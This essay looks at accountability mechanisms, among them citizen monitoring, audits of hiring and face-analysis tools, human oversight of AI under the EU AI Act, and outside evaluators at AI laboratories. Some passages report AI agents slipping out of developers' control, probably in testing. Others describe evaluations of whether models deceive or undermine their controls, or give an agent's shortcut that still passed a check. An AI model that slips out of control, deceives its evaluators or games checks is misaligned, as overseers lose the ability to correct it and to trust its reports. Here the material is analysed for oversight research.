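*Pitfalls of Participatory Programs* (Banerjee et al., 2010) describes an attempt to get parents in 280 villages in Uttar Pradesh, India, to press for better state schools. In some villages, an education charity held meetings about how the schools were doing and the powers of the village education committee. In others, it also taught residents to test children's reading, and in the most intensive version it trained volunteers to teach reading outside school. None of this increased parents' involvement with the state schools, although a minority of families used the reading classes.

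The village education committee was a poor means of putting pressure on teachers. As Fox points out, it consisted of the head teacher, the elected head of the village and three parents chosen by local officials. A quarter of the parent members denied belonging to it, and 92 per cent of villagers did not know it existed. The meetings focused on what children could read rather than what teachers did. Parents who learned that their children were behind still had no obvious way to make a teacher come to work.

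A trial in Uganda had far better results. Björkman and Svensson (*Power to the People*, 2009) studied public clinics in 50 communities. Local organisations held two rounds of village meetings in half of the communities, chosen at random. Residents compared their own experience of the clinic with the staff's account of it, and the two sides then agreed in writing on improvements. A year later, residents were monitoring their clinics more closely and outpatient visits had risen by 20 per cent. Fox reports that child deaths fell by a third. In more than a third of cases, the community had dissolved an ineffective oversight committee and elected a new one. Residents gained no power to dismiss a nurse. In a follow-up study, Björkman, Svensson and a colleague found that meetings without information about staff behaviour did not have the same effect.

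Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson later tested a similar programme at 376 Ugandan health centres. *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (2019) reports modest improvements in the quality of treatment and in patients' satisfaction, but no effect on use of the centres or on child mortality. It also reports little sign that citizens had put more pressure on staff. Child mortality had fallen across Uganda between the trials, which left less room for improvement, so the second trial does not prove the first one wrong. Still, the second trial was several times larger, and its findings make the dramatic result in the first 50 communities a weak basis for expecting the same elsewhere.

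### Fox's "voice" and "teeth"

Findings like these had led many development experts to call the evidence on citizen monitoring "mixed". Fox reread 25 quantitative evaluations and argued that they had tested two different kinds of programme. He calls a programme "tactical" if it gives local people information and relies on them to act on it. A "strategic" programme also protects people who speak up, links them with others beyond the village, and changes how government works so that officials respond. He attributes most of the disappointing results to tactical programmes and finds the strategic ones much more promising.

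He sums up the difference as "voice" versus "teeth". Voice means gathering and representing the views of people officials usually ignore. Teeth means a government's capacity to respond, which includes investigating complaints and changing officials' incentives as well as punishing them. He compares a tactical programme to a vaccine dose that is too small. If the dose fails, that does not show that vaccination is useless.

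One of his examples is an Indian experiment by Leonid Peisakhin and Paul Pinto on applications for food ration cards. Officials ignored most applicants. Those who also used the right-to-information law to ask about their application's progress consistently succeeded, and only a bribe worked as well. An official who fails to answer such a request can be fined, and the researchers suspected that officials also feared for their promotion. The information mattered here because officials had a legal duty to provide it, backed by a penalty.

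Fox's explanation fits many of the cases, but his evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from the individual experiments. He sorted the programmes after their results had come in, and he acknowledges that his successful examples are strategic to varying degrees and do not prove the general claim. Because a strategic programme does several things at once, it is hard to tell which of them worked. The explanation also risks being circular if "teeth" means a government's capacity to respond and nobody measures that capacity before seeing whether the government responds. The Ugandan clinic programmes, one of his leading successes, did much less well at scale, though a defender of Fox could reply that they had little government reform behind them and so lacked teeth from the start.

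### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to disclose information about AI hiring tools since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor examine it for bias each year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The summary gives an "impact ratio" for each sex and ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most frequently selected group. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a very low one and keep using the tool.

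Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer has no such tool or is hiding one.

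The fines can be substantial. The first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts separately, so 200 days could cost an employer almost $300,000. The weak point is detection. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department in charge had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same companies and identified at least 17 possible cases. The deterrence condition fails here too, though for the opposite reason from the case of the inspectors who detect violations but cannot act on them.

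Stricter enforcement would lead more employers to publish their ratios, which is all the law requires. Gaikwad and colleagues summarise the research as showing that the scheme established procedural compliance and left other mechanisms to correct problems. A rejected applicant might use a low ratio in a discrimination lawsuit, which gives an employer with bad results a reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool.

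### Canada's register and its visa assessment

The Canadian government publishes a register of the AI systems that federal bodies use. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a study that describes the register as letting people see the systems but not contest them. For some systems, departments also publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about a system's risks and safeguards. The weighted answers determine an impact level from I to IV, and higher levels bring stricter requirements, so the assessment has some effect inside the government even if the public never reads it.

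Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, examined the assessment of a system that sorts visitor-visa applications from abroad by risk, which affects how quickly officials process them. The immigration department had published the assessment with a review by the National Research Council, a federal research body. The researchers compared these documents with Reddit discussions among people going through the Canadian immigration process. The documents described procedures and safeguards, but the applicants wanted to know why a case had stalled or failed. They compared their cases with those of strangers and formed theories, which could easily be wrong, about how the system worked.

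Das and colleagues also found that the assessment did not adequately capture the harm of waiting. Months of uncertainty seriously harm someone who has a family event to attend or a job that depends on the visa, even if they eventually get it.

People who post on Reddit are not a representative sample of applicants, and the study did not examine whether publication changed the department's behaviour. But it is relevant to the premise that information reaches people who care. These applicants cared a great deal, and the information was public, but it did not tell them what they needed to know. Even if they had understood it perfectly, they would have had little leverage, because no other country can issue a Canadian visa and foreign visitors do not vote in Canadian elections.

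### The audits of face analysis

Publicity about AI has sometimes changed conduct quickly. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial software that classifies a person's sex from a photograph. It used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and published the error rates of three vendors by name. No vendor's error rate for lighter-skinned men was above 1 per cent. For darker-skinned women, it was 20.8 per cent for Microsoft, 34.7 per cent for IBM and 34.5 per cent for Face++, a Chinese company's product.

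Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three vendors had released new versions, though nobody had ordered them to. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, 17.0 per cent at IBM and 4.1 per cent at Face++. It was 31.4 per cent at Amazon and 22.5 per cent at Kairos, two companies that the first audit had left out.

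The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that being named made a difference, but it is not a controlled experiment. Nobody had run the test on those two companies before, so they may have been improving as well. The named vendors also knew which kind of test they had failed and could have tuned their products to it. Lower error rates also did not settle whether the police, for example, should use face analysis at all.

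The auditors had several advantages that the New York law does not provide. They could buy access to the software and test it without the vendors' permission, so no vendor could keep its results from being published. A single table showed that one company's product was much worse than another's, and business customers could switch. Fixing the problem was also fairly cheap, since the vendors could retrain their software and keep selling it. In New York, the employer controls both the tool and the publication of the audit, and a job applicant who sees a bad impact ratio can rarely afford to boycott the employer.

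The benefits office is more like the visa department than Microsoft because its claimants cannot go elsewhere. Exposure is therefore most likely to work through an election, as it may have done in the Indonesian villages. It would work better if dropping the system were cheap, and less well if the city had already budgeted for the savings. Even after a successful press campaign, the office could retire the system for everyone from next month and still refuse to repay what it has already taken from the claimant, unless somebody has the power to make it repay her.

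## What a human supervisor needs in order to overrule a system

The caseworker was the last person who could have stopped the cut to the claimant's payments before it took effect. A tribunal might restore her money after six months, but the caseworker could have rejected the proposal that morning. Many laws and company policies rely on a human supervisor of this kind. The caseworker's screen had a "reject" button, but whether they could really use it depended on what they knew, how much time they had and how their manager would have reacted.

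### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of supervision, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a supervisor is effective only if four conditions hold:

- *Causal power*: the supervisor can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: they know enough to recognise the risk and what would avert it.
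- *Self-control*: they can choose any of the available actions and carry it through.
- *Fitting intentions*: they want to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

How much of each is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button. The supervisor of a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report problems to the developer.

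A caseworker who meets three of the conditions can still fail the claimant. If the software sends every rejection to a queue that nobody reads, the cut goes ahead however well the caseworker understands the case. Sterz and colleagues call this kind of choice a "pseudo-option", because it only seems to influence the system. If rejections do take effect but the screen shows only the number 86 and a proposed reduction, the caseworker has no reason to pick this claim out of forty. Even with a full income history on the screen, they may still miss the problem at the end of a long, monotonous shift. A caseworker who thinks most claimants are cheats might understand the case fully and still accept the cut.

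The employer has a large influence on whether a supervisor overrules a system. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must correct unfairness in an AI system's ranking of job applicants and also invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. They also suggest that supervisors who have to file a report after each override may leave some wrong outputs uncorrected. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the four conditions and adds that satisfying, well-designed work could make supervisors more likely to have intentions that fit their role.

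Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) are also required for moral responsibility. If they are right, an operator that denies its supervisors any of these cannot fairly blame them for the errors they let through.

### Supervising AI agents

A caseworker judges one proposal at a time, but the supervisor of an AI agent has to follow a long chain of actions. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. They say supervisors need to know what an agent can and cannot do, observe what it is doing, control its behaviour, and intervene in time when it fails.

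Knowledge and observation together roughly correspond to epistemic access. Separating them is useful because a scientist can know an agent's weaknesses well and still not see what it did on a particular run. Control and intervention both belong to causal power, but control begins before the agent starts, when its user can block access to certain files or require it to ask permission before deleting anything. Passi and Singh also make timeliness part of intervention, while Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as weakening the other conditions.

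Passi and Singh include no separate conditions for self-control and intentions. That may be reasonable for scientists who set an agent a task and want a sound result, but it would be a serious omission in a benefits office, where staff may have their own reasons to let an error pass.

The power to reject an output is of little use to a supervisor who cannot see how the system produced it, as one of the laboratory's tests shows. An agent had to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers could have rejected the result, but they had no reason to until they reviewed the agent's steps.

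Reviewing a system's steps can take longer than the task is worth. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the 7,230-word log would take about half an hour to read.

Passi and Singh found that developers put more effort into pause buttons and approval prompts than into helping users understand what an agent has done. They say this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. They recommend that operators decide in advance who may halt an agent, withdraw its access, order a rerun, or contest a result before anyone relies on it.

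### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility for human supervision of high-risk systems between the developer and the operator. Under Article 14, which Sterz and colleagues quote as the European Parliament approved it in 2024, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, supervisors must be able to:

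1. understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
2. remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

Sterz and colleagues find that this list includes most of their own conditions but has two gaps. It barely addresses intentions, because the law regulates conduct rather than motives, and it omits the system's inputs. Those inputs could be the most important thing to understand in the benefits case, where the score was wrong because of how the system treated an irregular income.

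The European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators to assign supervision to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If an operator has reason to think a system presents a risk, it must also suspend the system and inform the developer and the regulator.

The word "authority" is the Act's main protection against supervision in name only, but Article 26 does not define it or specify whether a manager may reverse a supervisor's rejection or how many cases one person may handle. A court might decide that a caseworker with no time to read a file lacks "the necessary support", but the Article also leaves operators free to organise their own resources for supervision, so an office could argue that staffing is its own decision.

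Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed them. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, so a benefits office in the EU has until December 2027 to give its caseworkers the authority that Article 26 requires. Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus also clarified a grace period in Article 111(2), so some older systems may have longer.

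### The assumption that staff have authority

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) rejects twelve common assumptions about supervision and illustrates each with a case.

| Assumption | Why the EDPS rejects it | Its example |
|---|---|---|
| Systems work only in the conditions they were built for | Real conditions vary | A Tesla on autopilot missed a white truck against a bright sky |
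| Systems hand unusual cases to a person | They may not recognise a case as unusual | A British symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | People defer to its output | Radiologists did worse when an AI system's suggestion was wrong |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | A person who simply defers adds nothing | Police in Durham often followed a score for the risk of reoffending |
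| Staff have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences or feel unqualified | Advisers could not change Britain's 2020 exam algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | They can combine their weaknesses | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic control |
| Staff have adequate means of overriding | Interfaces and office rules get in the way | Polish job centres discouraged overrides |
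| Explanations improve supervision | They can create false confidence | Clinicians trusted wrong advice that came with a simple explanation |
| Supervision makes up for a system's defects | Many errors are too subtle to notice | IBM's cancer adviser recommended unsafe treatments |
| Staff know what to do | Many lack training and clear instructions | Basque judges and police were unsure how to use a violence score |
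| Staff are able to do it | Attention drifts, and sudden handovers go badly | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television |
| Staff have fitting intentions | Employers may reward something else | Australian officials had targets for the number of debt notices |

The EDPS says staff may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. They may also feel unqualified to contradict a system that handles specialised data.

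Its example of the exam algorithm is not the best one for this point. The algorithm gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and an external advisory group had no power to change how the exams regulator applied it. But the group's members were outsiders whose role was only to advise, whereas the point is about employees who have a formal power they cannot use.

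The EDPS uses Polish job centres to illustrate a different assumption, but they also show how managers can undermine a supervisor's authority. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Client advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. In those offices, an adviser's override took effect only if the manager tolerated it, so the adviser did not have real authority.

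The Australian case, known as Robodebt, shows how an employer can discourage staff from using their power to overrule a system. From 2016 to 2019 the system compared tax records with the income people had reported to the benefits agency, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, and the EDPS considers that they had the theoretical power and understanding to override them. But management set targets for the volume of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review. The EDPS describes this as a failure of intentions. Management had created that failure, and new staff with the same targets would probably have behaved the same way.

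### Whether people catch wrong outputs

Experiments suggest that people often follow wrong advice from a system, even in their own field. In a 2023 *Radiology* study described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms using classifications suggested by an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. In a 2021 study, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short texts. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Explanations added to help supervisors may therefore make some errors harder to catch.

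A larger 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre involved 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received an AI system's recommendations and others did not. The researchers also compared a system designed to reduce bias with one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even where nobody had stated those interests. This is a different problem from inattention, because a supervisor may notice an unfair output and still accept it because it suits the employer.

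Figures from real workplaces are harder to interpret, because the rate at which people agree with a system doesn't show whether they reject the right recommendations. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. If the system were wrong in 5 per cent of cases, officers could have reached that figure by rejecting exactly those cases. They could also have reached it by rejecting 5 per cent at random, in which case they would catch only one error in twenty, and 19 out of 20 rejections would overturn a correct assessment.

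Airport security uses a method that could distinguish these two situations. Software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends the technique mainly to keep people alert, but it also measures how many errors they find. A benefits office could plant claims with wrong scores among the real ones and count how many of those scores its caseworkers reject.

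Such tests would need to keep planted errors rare. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is especially likely when a system is reliable, because people then have good reason to turn their attention to other tasks. Supervisors may therefore look more vigilant in a laboratory study where the system is often wrong than they would be at work.

Sterz and colleagues cite a study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) as an example of people identifying a system's mistakes, in this case erroneous algorithmic scores. Exposure to failures during training can reduce automation bias, and asking supervisors for their own judgement before they see the output may also help. But Sterz and colleagues note that the benefits of measures such as training seem inconsistent.

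### Green's objection to supervision policies

The researcher Ben Green thinks the evidence undermines human oversight policies. As Sterz and colleagues recount, he analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found that they commonly call for limits on fully automated decisions and stress the need for human discretion. He objects that such policies can legitimise flawed systems. For example, a city might hesitate to let a scoring system with a known error rate cut benefits by itself, but accept the same system if a caseworker has to approve each cut. If caseworkers cannot reliably catch the system's errors, their approval gives claimants almost no protection, even though it allowed the office to use the system.

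Green argues that institutions should have to show evidence that people can supervise a system before anyone requires them to do so. The EDPS shares part of his concern, warning that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect staff to catch its defects. It also quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that operators set "an impossible task" when they install automatic control because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check that it is working.

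Sterz and colleagues reply that nobody should dismiss human supervision before defining what makes it effective. Poor results, they argue, may only show that a condition for effectiveness was missing. This is a fair response to a sweeping rejection, but like Fox's defence of citizen monitoring, it risks being circular unless somebody checks in advance whether the conditions are met.

Better design can help supervisors. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that propose a set of answers, with a probability, chosen in advance, that the set includes the correct one. If the set has only one answer, the system decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate. The EDPS also discusses having two people judge the same case independently. It describes a proposal by Laux (2023) to build "institutionalised distrust" into supervision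 by rotating supervisors, making decisions collectively and publishing tests of how well supervisors perform.

These replies show that supervision can work, but Green can accept that and still demand evidence. The remaining dispute is about what the operator would do if a policy did not allow it to rely on a supervisor. If the benefits office would abandon the scoring system, a weak supervisor makes claimants worse off by keeping it in use, but even a caseworker who catches one error in five is an improvement if the office would otherwise run the system unsupervised.

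### The moral crumple zone

When supervision fails, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Passi and Singh apply the term to users of AI agents who are "better positioned to absorb blame than to prevent harm".

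The benefits office could use its caseworkers in this way. If a newspaper reported a series of wrongful cuts, the office could truthfully reply that a caseworker had approved each one. The public would take this to mean that somebody had been careless, although nobody could have examined forty files in a day.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. US accident investigators found that the distraction had kept the driver from reacting in time, and that Uber had not done enough to make sure she was supervising the car. The driver had some power to prevent the crash, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had relied on a person to stay alert in a car that mostly drove itself. Sterz and colleagues' account allows both to be responsible. An inquiry that examined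 only the driver would have missed Uber's inadequate supervision of its drivers, which the company could fix for its other cars.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how having little choice affects supervisors' own sense of responsibility. Its 274 participants each watched ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone. In every video the drone got into difficulty, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some groups, a simulated AI system had greyed out two, four or five of the actions as unsafe. In the last round, every action led to a crash.

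Participants left with only one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. The restrictions improved accuracy only in the single-action group, where participants had almost nothing to contribute. They could still refuse the action, but across all groups people rejected every option in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

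The participants were novices in a simulation, and the study measured how they felt rather than how others judged them. A real supervisor might feel blameless and still lose their job. Faas and colleagues also see a risk that designers will add a meaningless second option so that supervisors appear to have a choice.

### When the power to override is empty

A caseworker can keep the formal power to override a system but lose the practical ability to do it, as a calculation with invented figures for the benefits office shows. After breaks, telephone calls and meetings, the caseworker has six hours a day for claims, or 9 minutes for each of the day's 40 claims. Accepting a proposed cut takes 4 minutes. Checking it properly against several months of payslips takes 25 minutes, and rejecting it takes another 15 because the caseworker must write a justification. One proposal in five is wrong, and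 a proper check always reveals the error.

Checking all forty claims would take 1,000 minutes, and rejecting the eight wrong ones would take another 120, which is over three days' work in total. Accepting everything would take 160 minutes and leave the caseworker 200 to spare. Each proper check takes 21 minutes longer than accepting a claim unchecked, plus an average of 3 for rejections, so the caseworker has time for about eight checks. If they choose those claims at random, the results at different workloads are as follows.

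| Claims per day | Claims per hour | Minutes per claim | Proper checks possible | Wrong cuts caught, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 30 | 12 | All 2.4 |
| 40 | 6.7 | 9 | 8.3 | 1.7 of 8 |
| 80 | 13.3 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 0.3 of 16 |
| 90 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 of 18 |

A caseworker with a target of ninety claims a day has a working override button and official permission to use it, but checking even one claim properly would make them miss the target.

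Better information helps a supervisor only if they have time to use it. Suppose a caseworker's screen showed which scores depended on irregular income, and those were the only scores that were wrong. With forty claims to review, the caseworker could go straight to those scores and correct five of the eight errors, but with ninety they would have too little time for the information to make a difference.

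The personal cost of disagreeing can matter even when there is plenty of time. Suppose managers review every rejection, and a caseworker who rejects a correct cut gets a black mark. Accepting a wrong cut earns the same black mark, but only 5 per cent of these mistakes ever come to light. Let q be the caseworker's confidence that a cut is wrong. The risk of a black mark is 1 − q if they reject the cut and 0.05 × q if they accept it. Self-interest therefore favours rejection only if

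1 − q < 0.05 × q

which requires the caseworker to be more than 95 per cent sure. A caseworker who is 90 per cent sure that the claimant is entitled to her money is still safer cutting it. Many would reject the cut anyway, but then the claimant's protection depends on their willingness to act against their own interests.

Sterz and colleagues would not call this rejection a pseudo-option, because it would take effect if the caseworker chose it. In their terms, the pressure makes rejection unattractive and so affects the caseworker's intentions, but not their causal power. A better interface would therefore not reduce that pressure. If managers detected every wrongly accepted cut, the caseworker would need to be only just over 50 per cent sure that a cut was wrong for rejection to be the safer choice. The office could move towards this by reviewing a large random sample of acceptances and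 setting targets that count a proper check as more work than a click.

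## Regulators, boards and auditors that can halt a developer or operator

A benefits office that saves money on every cut has little reason to make it easier for caseworkers to reject one. If the office will not give up a faulty scoring system by itself, a regulator, a board or a court may have to make it stop. To do that reliably, such a body needs:

1. a legal power to order the halt;
2. information that it can get without the organisation's goodwill;
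3. members whom the organisation neither appoints nor pays;
4. enough staff to examine what it receives;
5. a penalty that the organisation would feel if it defied the order;
6. readiness to act.

Strength in one of these rarely makes up for the lack of another.

### The suspension of Cruise's permits

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her and dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) indefinitely suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a driver. The department's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites its power to suspend permits immediately when there is "an unreasonable risk to public safety".

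The DMV could suspend Cruise without going to court because Cruise needed its permission to put driverless cars on Californian roads. Cruise had five days to challenge the suspension, the Times of San Diego reported, but its cars had to stop in the meantime. The company then halted its driverless taxis across the United States, including in places where the DMV had no authority.

San Francisco's government had no such power. According to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city had earlier asked another state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, to set safety requirements before it let driverless taxis expand. The two regulators had overlapping jurisdiction, so either could still withdraw its permits from a company that satisfied the other.

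The DMV's weak point was access to information. KQED reported that the DMV suspended Cruise partly because the company had failed to disclose full details of the collision. According to the DMV, Cruise first showed officials footage that ended before the taxi dragged the woman, and they learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shared the full video promptly. If the DMV's account is right, it nearly missed the reason to use its unusually strong power. But treating withholding information as a ground for suspension also gives other operators a reason to be frank.

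### Getting information from an unwilling developer

California does not require a permit to train an AI model, so the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could not respond to the Hugging Face incident as the DMV had responded to the collision. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced that he had served the company with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on 29 September. He then filed a lawsuit on 16 November.

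The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, though it had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes a company spokesman as saying that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had found.

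A subpoena obliges the recipient to answer, but an investigator who does not know which records exist will struggle to show that some are missing. Bonta also needs a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, as he has requested. Unless the judge grants a temporary order, OpenAI can carry on until the case is over, whereas Cruise had to stop before it could argue its case.

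### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors can supply information that an organisation would not volunteer, but the organisation usually hires them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports how this affected auditors' honesty in an earlier experiment by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, who also ran the trial of extra factory inspections in Gujarat.

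Gujarat required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Over two years, the researchers and the state regulator changed the arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements ("back-checks").
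- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, but back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The same auditing firms reported more honestly in the reformed group while still reporting falsely low readings for plants that paid them directly, so differences in honesty between firms don't fully explain the result.

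The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest falls among the worst polluters. The auditors could not close plants themselves, but their reports mattered because the regulator had that power.

This is unusually strong evidence that independence improves an auditor's reports, because it comes from a randomised trial that checked their accuracy. The trial cannot show which change mattered most, since the plants received all the changes together. Back-checks are also harder for AI than for smoke. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions a second time, but two competent evaluators might disagree about whether a language model is deceptive because there is no agreed way to measure deception.

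### The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. At the end of that month, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). These steps are voluntary, so a company could drop its auditor without breaking the law.

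Anthropic was the first to name its evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The update also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

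Accenture does not fit that standard well. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it has a reason not to embarrass a partner. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. In the pilots that Anthropic was discussing, nonprofits would use their own money, but Anthropic would still decide which ones to invite.

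OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company saying the work supports its commitments under the accord. The assignments are narrow. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on the company's own tests of whether models deceive or manipulate. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

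Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI are the most detailed. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The evaluators may publish two reports. Under the conditions quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

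That last right is useful because it lets readers see where the evidence stops, but employees may not talk freely. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet existed for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

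A month earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, a colleague who heard both accounts might well hesitate to tell an evaluator anything.

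The companies have promised the evaluators access and publication, but no say over training or release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scheme "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions. The auditors in Gujarat had no power to close a plant either, but a regulator could act on their findings. OpenAI's evaluators report to the public and to OpenAI, so a regulator would have to take up their findings and use its own powers to act on them.

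A statute can make audits compulsory, as Illinois's audit law does. But unless someone other than the developer selects and pays the auditor, the incentives that Duflo and her colleagues found under Gujarat's old arrangement remain.

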